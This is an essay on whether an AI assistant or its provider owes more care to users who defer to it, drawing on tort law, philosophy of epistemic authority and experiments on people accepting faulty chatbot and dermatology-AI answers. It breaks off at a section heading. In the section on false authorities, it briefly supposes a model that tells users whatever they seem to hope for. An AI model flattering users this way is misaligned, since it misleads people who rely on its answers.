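# Should an AI assistant owe more care to users who defer to it?

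## What it would mean for a duty of care to grow with deference

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming someone by what one does or says. Doctors owe one to their patients and manufacturers to their customers, and many people think a professional's obligations become stricter when a client relies on the advice. Conversational AI systems now answer many questions that people used to take to professionals. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that, of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026, 34% use chatbots for health reasons and 22% use them to get information about treatments. Some of these people check the answers, while others defer to the chatbot and act on what they read without checking it. The question is whether an assistant, or its provider (the company that develops or deploys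 it and can be held responsible for it), owes more care to the people who defer.

Suppose two users who take warfarin, a blood thinner, ask the same assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it for a sore back. The assistant wrongly tells both of them that it is, when the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. User A mentions the answer to a pharmacist, who recommends something else. User B takes the ibuprofen at once and ends up in hospital. Did the assistant owe B more care than it owed A?

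The difference in outcome does not settle this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, a person who sues for negligence has to show that someone's carelessness caused an injury, and tort law (the law of private wrongs) has no counterpart to the crime of attempt. So B might have grounds to sue, but A has none, however careless the answer was. That would be true even if both users had the same claim to care. The relevant question is what the assistant or its provider should have done before either user acted.

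### Deference, dependence and vulnerability

Deference means adopting another's judgment in place of one's own, with little or no checking. It comes in degrees, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a range from instrumental reliance, where the user treats the assistant as a tool, to near-total deference. A user's deference doesn't show that the source merits the trust. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats authority as relative to a particular person, so an assistant might be an authority on warfarin for B but not for A's pharmacist.

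A failure to check is evidence of deference, but not proof. In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, 19% of the adults who had used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Someone in that position might doubt the assistant's answer but act on it anyway, and from the outside would look just like B.

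Two other conditions often accompany deference. Dependence is difficulty in functioning or deciding without the assistant. Vulnerability consists of circumstances, such as illness or crisis, that make a person easier to harm or less able to judge. A few cases show that the three come apart:

- A cardiologist whose child has just died asks about sleeping tablets, and corrects the dose that the assistant suggests. She is vulnerable and does not defer.
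- A healthy man with a steady job and good friends believes whatever the assistant tells him. If it went offline he would ask someone else. He defers, but he is neither vulnerable nor dependent.
- A programmer can no longer get through a working day without the assistant, yet tests every line it writes. She depends on it without deferring to it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also separate vulnerability from deference in *Who's in Charge?*, their study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025. They rated each conversation from none to severe on separate scales for vulnerability, "reliance and dependency" and "authority projection", which means treating the AI as a superior whose judgment outranks the user's own. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300 and severe authority projection in notably fewer, so these cannot simply be the same people.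 Authority projection is also stronger than deference, since B may defer to the assistant while thinking of it as a handy reference book. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a fault in itself, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors, often rightly.

Some philosophers use "vulnerability" more widely. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, discuss Robert Goodin's view that a person is always vulnerable to some particular agent, with respect to some particular interest. In this sense, B's deference is itself a kind of vulnerability to the assistant. The narrower sense is more helpful here because it lets us ask whether deference matters on its own. A and B have the same medical risk because they both take warfarin, and the difference between them is that A checked the assistant's answer.

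### What exactly could grow

The claim that a duty of care "grows" with deference could mean that deference creates the duty, that it increases how much precaution the duty requires, or that it changes which precautions the duty requires.

Reliance can create a duty. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that it does so between AI developers and users. A fiduciary is someone legally bound to act loyally in the interests of a person who has entrusted something to them. On Lange's account, a developer either is a fiduciary or is not. Every fiduciary developer owes duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor, and only the demands of those duties vary. The demands depend on the system's purpose, and they become stricter the more personal disclosure it invites and the longer it is designed to keep people engaged. A companion app therefore has to meet a higher standard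 than a productivity tool. Lange thinks the developer of a general-purpose assistant also becomes a fiduciary when someone uses it for months and entrusts it with personal context. A single question about ibuprofen probably would not be enough. The demands rise with the reliance that the design solicits, not with how much B in particular defers.

The ordinary duty of care has a lower threshold. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes it as a requirement to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and traces it to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case on which negligence claims came to be based. When someone asks whether two drugs are safe together, the harm from a wrong answer is clearly foreseeable. If that is the test, A and B are both owed the duty as soon as they ask, and deference isn't needed to create it.

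Deference could still affect the standard of care, which is how much precaution the duty demands once it exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal economist Richard Posner holds that people should take a precaution when its cost (C) is less than the probability of the injury it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or C < P × L.

Deference affects how much checking is worthwhile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the assistant gets this kind of question wrong once in 1,000 times, and acting on a wrong answer causes $20,000 of harm. The expected loss is $20 per question for users like B, but $2 for users like A, whose pharmacists catch nine in ten errors. If checking an answer against a drug database costs $5, it would be worth doing for B but not for A.

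But both users send the assistant the same words. KFF found that 58% of adults who used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. This is only a rough measure of how many check before acting, since some may have acted before they saw the doctor. If the other 42% are like B, the average expected loss is $9.56 per question, and the $5 check is worth doing for everyone. So a rule can be the same for all users and still require more care because some of them defer, much as the rule of reasonable driving requires a lower speed outside a school.

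The kind of care also matters. Accuracy protects everyone, and it protects B most because B has nothing else to catch an error. A warning about bleeding helps if B reads and heeds it. A referral to a pharmacist would put B in A's position, provided that B follows it and can get to one. For the people in KFF's poll who turned to AI because they could not afford a provider, "see your doctor" may be useless advice. Restraint, meaning that the assistant declines to give a verdict, would have spared B this error but would also have withheld all the correct answers.

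*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, counts excessive caution as a real risk. It asks the model to treat users as "intelligent adults" while also attending to their long-term wellbeing. It warns that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that does not serve the person, might generalize into one more concerned with covering itself than with helping. Rogers and colleagues similarly warn that protecting vulnerable people can become paternalistic unless it also supports their capacity to decide for themselves. More care for B might therefore mean explaining the interaction well enough for B to judge the answer, and it need not mean telling B less.

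Lange adds that the fiduciary duty of care includes a duty to investigate, which no single answer could satisfy. A developer that could detect a pattern of harm among users but does not look for one breaches the duty of care, even if its other decisions turn out well.

### The assistant and its provider

Most of these precautions could be the responsibility of either the assistant or the company that built it, and it matters which. Under current law, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, an AI system is property. It bears no duties and incurs no direct liability, so any legal duty to B falls on a person or a company.

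*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) distinguishes legal personhood, a status that allows an entity to hold rights or duties, from moral agency, which concerns internal motivations. A newborn has legal personhood without an adult's legal capacity. An AI system's lack of legal personhood does not by itself rule out moral obligations.

We can judge what the assistant did without resolving that, just as an inspector can call a guardrail inadequate without supposing that it failed in its duty. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* makes the same point about AI systems, whose values, probability estimates and attitude to risk can be evaluated by how well they satisfy a duty of care. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes two ways of bringing AI agents under legal rules. The first is to adapt human concepts to them, for instance by working out what a "reasonable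 robot" would do, and this is the approach to take if AI agents are to have legal duties themselves. The second is to design them to refrain from conduct that would be a legal wrong if a human engaged in it. Under the second approach, we would judge the ibuprofen answer by whether a human adviser who gave it would have been careless, regardless of the assistant's inner life.

The provider's obligations do not depend on settling the issue either. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) draws a comparison with a financial adviser who wins a client's trust over months by following a playbook her firm wrote. Because the firm designed the process, knew that it would produce reliance, and profits from it, the firm has obligations to the client, whatever the adviser may also owe. Those obligations would be the same if an assistant took the adviser's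 place. But the case concerns long relationships, and it applies to B only to the extent that the assistant's design contributed to B's trust.

Under Lange's fiduciary account, each duty falls on whoever controls the relevant decision when one company trains a model and another deploys it. These decisions include which training objectives to set and how to monitor users.

The assistant and its provider also have different evidence of deference. The assistant has the conversation, in which B might write "great, taking two now", and a duty that grows with deference would require it to respond to such signs. The provider cannot know about B in advance, but it can learn from surveys and usage data that a large share of users will behave as B did, so its duty would require designing and testing for deference across all its users.

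### Three answers

One answer is that the duty grows with deference. A model for this is Goodin's principle of protecting the vulnerable. As Rogers and colleagues present it, the principle is that the more one party's choices can affect another's interests, the greater that party's responsibility to protect those interests, however the other became vulnerable. Whether B took the ibuprofen depended only on the assistant's answer. On this view, B therefore had a stronger claim to care than A, and B's decision not to ask anyone else does not weaken that claim.

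Others would hold that the duty is the same for everyone. The nearest legal model is the "ultrasensitive plaintiff rule", under which people cannot recover damages for exposure to things they are unusually sensitive to. By analogy, B's readiness to act at once is a fact about B alone and does not change what the assistant owed. The analogy is weakest in treating B as unusual. If something like four in ten users do not follow up, B is an ordinary user, and a provider that applies one standard to everybody may have to set it at the level of care B needs, which could be demanding.

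The remaining answer is that the duty depends on whether the deference was invited or reasonable. Rogers and colleagues cite Eva Kittay's objection to Goodin, that how one person came to be vulnerable to another affects what the other owes. Lange's fiduciary account requires both an undertaking by the developer, which the system's design can express without a contract, and reasonable reliance by the user. An assistant can meet one of these conditions without the other. One given the character, tone and role of a trusted family doctor might invite deference that its record does not justify, while users might reasonably defer to a plain reference tool with an excellent record even though it does not invite them to. Someone who holds this view has to decide whether one condition is enough.

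The answers would differ more if the assistant had told both users to ask a pharmacist before taking anything, and B had ignored it. On Goodin's principle, B is as exposed as before, and the responsibility to protect B is just as great. Under a single standard, the only question is whether that advice was an adequate precaution for users in general. On the last view, the answer depends on B's history with the assistant, particularly whether months of confident, correct answers had led B to treat such advice as a formality.

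## Being an authority and being treated as one

B's deference was reasonable only if the assistant was in a better position than B to know about drug interactions and B had some reason to think so. Philosophers call a source in that position an epistemic authority. A source has perceived authority when a user treats it as an epistemic authority, whether or not it is one.

### What makes a source an authority

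The definition in *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) combines being an authority with being treated as one. A source is a recognized epistemic authority for a person, in some domain and at some time, if the person correctly believes that the source is able and prepared to help them reach an epistemic goal in that domain, and the source has this ability because its position there is substantially better than theirs.

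S's belief must exist and be correct, which excludes both a convincing charlatan and a brilliant doctor whom nobody recognizes. "Able and prepared to help" excludes a specialist who cannot make herself understood or will not answer. The advantage must be substantial, and Jäger would not normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The definition includes a time because sources change. If a doctor whose advice used to be sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. The definition also includes a goal because one scientist may know more facts in a field while another understands it better, and which of them to ask depends on whether you want an answer or an explanation.

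In *False Authorities*, Jäger (2024) argues that an authority must reliably exercise its ability to help, as well as have that ability. He supports this performance condition with the case of Larry Nassar, the US gymnastics team doctor who sexually abused patients under the pretense of treating them. Nassar had the medical knowledge to inform his patients, and they rightly believed he had it, but he deceived them about which treatments were appropriate. The condition also matters for AI systems, which can count as sources under Jäger's definition. A model that would pass a pharmacology exam but tells users whatever they seem to hope for has the competence of an authority but fails the performance condition.

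Authority also differs from expertise. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defines experts as people who have more true beliefs and fewer false ones about their subject than most people do, and a very substantial number of true beliefs in total. That threshold is the same whoever is asking, but authority is relative to a person. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandson on how fish breathe without being an ichthyologist. So even an assistant that performs "at expert level" may not be an authority for a particular user, who may need a kind of help that it cannot give.

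### Should an authority's verdict replace your own reasons?

Suppose the assistant really is an authority for B. According to Zagzebski's preemption thesis (*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, 2014), the fact that an authority believes something should replace B's other reasons for or against believing it, not just be added to them.

Zagzebski adapts her account of epistemic authority from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz held that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out themselves. A resident who follows the fire chief's evacuation route is more likely to get out than one who plans a route alone, and adding turns of their own would defeat the purpose. For belief, Zagzebski argues that I should accept a source as an authority if I conscientiously judge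 that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by trying to figure out the matter myself. A second version replaces "reach the truth" with "form a belief that will survive my own reflection". She thinks both are compatible with autonomy, since a person who governs herself well will recognize when someone else is better placed to judge.

The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose an assistant answers yes-or-no questions about drug safety correctly 90% of the time, a user's own guesses are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 questions, we would expect both to be right on 63, only the assistant on 27, only the user on 7, and neither on 3. A user who always adopts the assistant's answer gets 90 right. A user who weighs the two opinions equally and tosses a coin on the 34 disagreements gets 63 + 17 = 80 right, ten fewer than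 by deferring.

Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption, points out that this argument omits a third option, suspending judgment. If the user suspends judgment whenever the two disagree, the score is 63 right, 3 wrong and 34 undecided. That means far fewer right answers, but also 3 errors instead of 10, and someone with a sore back who can ask a pharmacist about the undecided cases might well prefer it. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that a user who also suspends judgment when the authority does will still have the better record. She concedes that someone who cares more about avoiding falsehood than about gaining truth has reason to withhold belief more often.

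### The total-evidence reply

Critics of preemption think that an authority's verdict should carry great weight but be considered alongside a person's other reasons. Katherine Dormandy argues that when a layperson has a good independent reason for something that an authority also believes, the two together support it better than the authority's word alone. This holds in the example, where the assistant is right in 63 of the 66 cases in which the user agrees with it (about 95%) and in 27 of the 34 in which she disagrees (about 79%). The user should still go with the assistant every time, but if she discards her own opinion, she loses the information about which answers most need checking.

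How much laypeople gain by adding their own reasons to an authority's view depends on whether their errors are independent of the authority's. Preemptionists reply that an authority has often considered those reasons already, so adding them counts them twice. An assistant may well have learned from the same websites as the user, and then their agreement would be much weaker evidence. Jäger doubts that the double-counting objection works in general, because if an authority finds a layperson's reason convincing, that is further evidence.

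The case for total evidence is stronger when the layperson has a fact that the authority lacks. A third user, C, takes warfarin but asks only whether ibuprofen is good for a sore back. The assistant says yes, which is a fine answer for most adults. C vaguely remembers a warning about painkillers on the warfarin leaflet. If C lets the assistant's answer replace that memory, C ends up worse off than before asking.

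Constantin and Grundmann defend preemption against cases of this kind. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and cannot see it. They say the layperson may rely on her own eyes because the question is no longer within the astronomer's domain of authority. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose her authority over the question even if the layperson did see the comet, which is an odd result. Their defense doesn't fit C's case either. Whether ibuprofen is safe for C is still a pharmacological question, and C has one of the facts needed to answer it.

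Jennifer Lackey's objection is about how people choose authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's leaders are the best guides to the truth, and under preemption, he should then discard whatever doubts he has. Jäger answers that such leaders are not authorities on his definition, because they are not better placed to know. This answer saves the thesis but doesn't help the person inside the group, who can't tell from the definition whom to trust.

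Among the critics, Lackey thinks preemption is never the right response, while Jäger and Dormandy allow it when a layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. One argument against encouraging everyone to weigh everything comes from Thomas Grundmann, who in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* traces some of the present distrust of experts to the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking.

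The dispute makes little practical difference for B, who had no opinion about ibuprofen and warfarin to weigh against the assistant's answer. It matters a great deal for C. If users should set their own reasons aside, their safety depends on how well the assistant understands their circumstances, and C hadn't mentioned the most important one.

### Can an AI system be an authority?

These accounts were developed to describe people, and some philosophers doubt that they apply to machines. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that philosophers usually define an authority as someone who gives us information through testimony because of superior knowledge or ability. Most also think that testimony requires an intention to communicate. If AI systems have no beliefs or intentions, they cannot be authorities in this sense, however accurate they are.

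*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes three responses that Rico Hauswald considers: denying that language models are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or changing the definition of an authority. Hauswald chooses the third. On his functional account, users defer to a language model when they treat its outputs as indicators of the truth that are strong enough for them to believe what the outputs suggest. Authority then depends on a reliable relationship between the outputs and the facts.

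Bell objects that the functional account counts too many things as authorities. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so they would be an authority on it. The account could exclude tree rings by adding Jäger's requirement that the source be able and prepared to help people with their own epistemic goals. An assistant can give such help by answering follow-up questions, and the requirement does not obviously require it to have beliefs. Zagzebski allows that a GPS device can be authoritative for a driver, although she thinks that trust between persons adds something important.

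Mizrahi has two other reasons for denying language models this status. The first is that they are "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense of producing speech without regard for whether it is true. Hauswald, in the title of his reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asks why there shouldn't be reliable ones. That seems a fair question, because a thermometer can be reliable even though it can't care about truth. The second reason is that language models cannot take responsibility for their outputs. Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, similarly holds that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. On that view, if a provider disclaimed all responsibility for medical answers, it would be unreasonable to believe them, even if they were nearly always right. Accountability gives a provider a motive to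 be careful and gives B someone to complain to, but it is hard to see how a disclaimer alone could make the answers less likely to be true.

The demand for reasons is harder to dismiss. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems lack the understanding that expertise requires, though a human and an AI system working together can be an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* accepts that some AI systems are authorities but rejects preemption for them, partly because a user who drops her own reasons for a bare verdict has no reasons left. Many assistants now display their reasoning, but this can impress users without helping them judge the answer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* also warns that AI systems give few of the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that help people spot a failing human authority.

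Its alternative is to defer to a recognized AI authority by default, and to withhold or reconsider that deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

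The first two of these conditions depend on error rates for particular kinds of question, which the provider is much better placed to measure than B is. The third requires a second opinion, which A got from the pharmacist. Only the fourth depends on what the user already knows, and it would have helped C if C had realized the leaflet was relevant. So a user can follow this advice exactly and still defer to a bad answer, because nobody has told her about the errors. This is one argument for placing some of the burden on providers. *Epistemic Deference to AI* itself requires that systems demonstrate sustained accuracy, undergo continuing reliability checks and give users the means to detect when one of the conditions applies.

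The paper, from 2025, concludes that few current systems easily meet these requirements. Its evidence about AI performance came from 2024, when competition-level mathematics was still listed as a weakness, and AI systems have become much better at mathematics since. Even on the older evidence, some systems could read medical scans more accurately than doctors, and according to the paper, narrow imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come close to justifying deference. A layperson would be unwise to trust her own hunch over such a system's verdict, so some deference to AI is warranted. But a good record with scans doesn't validate a system for questions about drug interactions, and the first of the four conditions addresses this limit.

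### Moral advice

A woman with dementia wants to stay in her own home, where she has fallen twice. Her daughter asks an assistant whether it would be wrong to move her into a care home. The assistant says it would not, and the daughter arranges the move. Many people would find the daughter's deference more troubling than B's deference about ibuprofen, even if the advice was good. Is there anything wrong with it?

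She can defer on the factual parts of the question, such as how likely another fall is and what care at home would cost, as B might about drugs. Zagzebski thinks that taking a moral belief on authority can be justified in the same way as taking any other belief on authority, and she regards refusing to do so as an incoherent kind of egoism. But she thinks nobody can get moral understanding from testimony, although other people can help us toward it.

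That distinction explains much of the unease. A daughter who has only the verdict cannot explain the decision to her mother, and she won't know whether the decision is still right if her mother's condition improves. B can avoid a bleed without that kind of understanding. By Jäger's definition, a source may be an authority relative to the goal of having true moral beliefs but not relative to the goal of understanding them.

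But moral deference can be reasonable even when it leaves the daughter without a full understanding of why her decision is right. If she is exhausted and resentful, and knows that this is distorting her judgment, deferring to a wise friend may be the responsible thing to do. Her mother has more to gain from the right decision than from her daughter reaching it unaided.

A more serious difficulty is finding out whether the adviser is reliable. The layperson can look for the comet, and a pharmacist can look up the interaction. We can't check a moral adviser's record in the same way, because deciding which of its past answers were right takes moral judgment, and the person deferring doubts her own. John Cottingham makes a related objection to Zagzebski, that moral outlooks are products of history and the authorities we choose may share our blind spots. She replies that people in very different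 periods can still recognize the wisdom of figures such as Socrates and the Buddha, and that traditions preserve it. An assistant's moral judgments have no such history, though it can pass on what the traditions contain.

Jäger describes a "Socratic authority", who may not know the answer but introduces people to new reasons and helps them see how the ones they already have fit together. An assistant could do this for the daughter by asking what her mother feared about leaving and what she would accept in exchange for staying. If a duty of care does grow with moral deference, this seems a better way to meet it than giving a more confident verdict or refusing to discuss the matter.

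### Four combinations

Bartsch, Neuberger and colleagues argue in *Epistemic authority in the digital public sphere* that those who claim epistemic authority need both a perceived advantage in knowledge and an actual one. Either can occur without the other, so there are four cases. The table shows the expected loss per question in each, using invented figures. As before, acting on a wrong answer costs $20,000, and users who check catch nine in ten errors. The assistant with an actual advantage is wrong once in 1,000 times, while the one without it is wrong three times in ten, which is no better than the user's own guess.

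| | User defers | User checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merited authority | $20 | $2 |
| Unmerited authority | $6,000 | $600 |

Deference multiplies the loss by ten in both rows, adding $18 in the first and $5,400 in the second. On Posner's test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, both increases justify some extra care for users who defer. The first would justify a cheap database check, and the second much more, including declining to answer.

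A heightened duty of care is most plausible when users defer heavily to an assistant that doesn't merit it. Even then, the size of the harm depends on what the user would otherwise have done. If the assistant is no better than a guess, someone who would have asked a pharmacist loses a great deal by trusting it, while someone who had no access to a pharmacist and would have guessed anyway may lose nothing.

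How a source came to be treated as an authority it isn't also seems relevant. Jäger distinguishes fake authorities, who want people to treat them as authorities, from unintended ones. His example of an unintended authority is Uma Narayan, an Indian professor at a Western university whom students consulted about Indian novels and goddess worship, though neither was her field. Narayan had done nothing to invite this, and Emmalon Davis, who discusses the case, thinks it wronged her. A provider that markets a weak assistant as a doctor resembles the fake authorities. A provider whose general-purpose assistant attracts medical questions may start out more like Narayan, but once it can see from its usage data that people rely on the assistant for medical advice, it can no longer claim to be surprised.

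When users defer heavily to an assistant that merits its authority, it plausibly owes them extra care too. That care would consist in keeping its answers accurate and correcting errors when they come to light. It shouldn't include discouraging deference, which serves these users well. In the two cases where users check the answers, deference gives no reason for extra care. An unreliable assistant still exposes these users to a $600 loss, which is a reason to improve it for everyone. Users who distrust a reliable assistant miss out on correct answers, a loss that isn't included in the table.

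An assistant can be in more than one of these positions in a single conversation. Someone who has rightly trusted it about drug interactions might then ask whether a new pain in the calf needs urgent attention, which may be impossible to answer without an examination. The user has no reason to notice the difference, and the earlier good answers make the next one more persuasive. If the assistant owes users who defer to it anything beyond accuracy, it should plausibly tell them when they have asked a question of this kind.

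## How far people defer to AI, and what happens when it is wrong

The examples so far used invented figures for how often an assistant is wrong and how many users catch its errors. Several recent experiments measured what people do with wrong AI answers, and one large study looked for deference in real conversations. Most of the experiments used models from 2023 or 2024. The model's age matters less where the researchers chose which answers would be wrong, because those experiments test the people more than the model.

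### Reasoning problems with a faulty chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants made a total of 9,593 attempts at questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Every problem in the test has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

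Participants could choose how much to consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and whether to follow its answers. They didn't know that its instructions made it give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong answer on others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it.

People without access to the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 15. The averages for people with access include the questions, almost half of the total, on which they never opened the chatbot. Those who consulted it followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

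The 79.8% figure probably overstates how much people deferred. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people tend to reach by themselves, so some who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random. The faulty chatbot turned roughly three in ten of the answers people would have got right alone into wrong ones (14.3 points out of 45.8). The accurate chatbot corrected almost half of the answers they would have got wrong.

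Having the chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, and those without it at 65, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Their confidence was still somewhat informative, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being correct. But someone in B's position could not rely on doubt to prompt a call to the pharmacist.

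People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes. In the first experiment, a person one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

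The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, they answered 32.6% of questions correctly, compared with 46.9% for participants with unlimited time. Hurried participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when it was accurate and 12.1% when it was faulty. Hurried participants with an accurate chatbot therefore did much better than unhurried participants working alone, so deference can be a sensible policy.

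In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery for $20, and told them immediately after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, while the comparison group rejected 20.0%. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) presents this as the optimistic finding, and quotes Nave as wanting AI that helps people when it is right without harming them when it is wrong.

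The incentives and feedback did not bring that about. They also raised the accuracy of people's unaided answers from 42.4% to 64.2%. With a faulty chatbot, accuracy was 30.7% in the comparison group and 45.5% in the group with incentives and feedback, a drop of about 12 points and 19 points respectively. People who did better alone had more correct answers to lose, and even after several corrections they still accepted most of the bad advice. The design doesn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, and B would lack that feedback, learning that the answer about ibuprofen was wrong only when the bleeding starts.

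Across all three experiments, people who had consulted a faulty chatbot adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. The experiments used puzzles chosen because they mislead people, little was at stake, and the chatbot was wrong half the time, so this rate is not an estimate of the share of patients who would take a dangerous drug on a chatbot's advice.

### Skin cancer and the persuasive explanation

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, Nature Medicine, August 2026) describes a study in which 623 laypeople judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, with and without an AI system's prediction, which was right for ten images and wrong for two. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), gives the detailed figures.

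Xu and colleagues showed every participant the prediction but varied what came with it. Some participants saw only the system's confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The table shows by how many percentage points each version raised or lowered participants' accuracy.

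| What came with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped people most when the system was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. The system was right five times out of six, so the net effect was a gain of about 7.7 (five-sixths of 13.4 minus one-sixth of 21.1). If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, the explanation would stop helping overall if accuracy fell below about 61%. The differences in the last column are small enough that they could be due to chance. When the system was wrong, the written explanation did more harm than the bare prediction, and that difference was narrowly statistically significant.

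These averages count all errors equally, though some are more harmful than others. Someone who wrongly suspects a harmless mole may waste an appointment, while someone wrongly reassured about a melanoma could die. Most of the improvement came from people recognizing harmless moles, so the gain in accuracy did not necessarily make them safer.

In this study, the AI's errors lowered people's accuracy more than its correct answers raised it, the reverse of what Shaw and Nave found. Most of this difference may come from how well people did unaided. Xu and colleagues' participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own, so they had more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix. Assuming they were equally accurate on both kinds of image, the written explanations corrected about 44% of their mistakes and turned about 30% of their correct answers into wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment,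 the corresponding figures were 46% and 31%. The assumption is rough, but the figures suggest that people deferred to a similar extent in two quite different tasks.

Xu and colleagues found that when GPT-4V's explanations misled people, it had usually applied genuine criteria, such as asymmetry or an irregular border, to features that were faint or only partly present, and had rarely invented symptoms. A layperson who reads that one half of a mole doesn't match the other will probably look again and see a mismatch. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made GPT-4V sound confident, so differently worded explanations might have misled fewer people.

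### Does expertise protect people?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians had to name the disease in a photograph, choosing from dozens of conditions with no patient history. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions made almost no difference to their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians were resilient to the system's errors.

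But physicians who are right about one time in nine have very few correct answers for a wrong suggestion to change, so the result would look much the same if they had been following the system's errors. Most of the time they would only have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among the students than among the physicians. So expertise probably does help people catch errors, but we can't tell how much from the comparison with laypeople, who did a different task.

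By the same measure, deferential laypeople were less accurate than the others before they saw any AI advice, at 65.8% against 72.5%. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because each person saw only two wrong predictions, and someone who is bad at the task is likely to get both images wrong without deferring at all. If the gap is real, the people who most need help are also the least able to notice when the help is bad. The deferential group also gained the most from the AI's assistance, catching up with everyone else.

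### Seeing the AI's answer first

B asked the assistant before forming any opinion about ibuprofen. Many people who consult a chatbot probably do the same, which might make them more deferential than if they had committed to a guess first. Xu and colleagues tested this by having some participants answer before they saw the AI's prediction, while others saw the prediction from the start and later reconsidered their answer with the prediction hidden.

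Among laypeople, the share who were fully deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, but this could have been chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in those who received written explanations. The order did not make a significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, says clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first were "noticeably more likely to defer to it". The abstract in Nature Medicine says more cautiously that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The abstract's wording fits the figures better. This experiment gives little reason to expect that users would make fewer mistakes if they were asked for their own view before getting an answer, though asking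 them sounds sensible.

### Medical conversations

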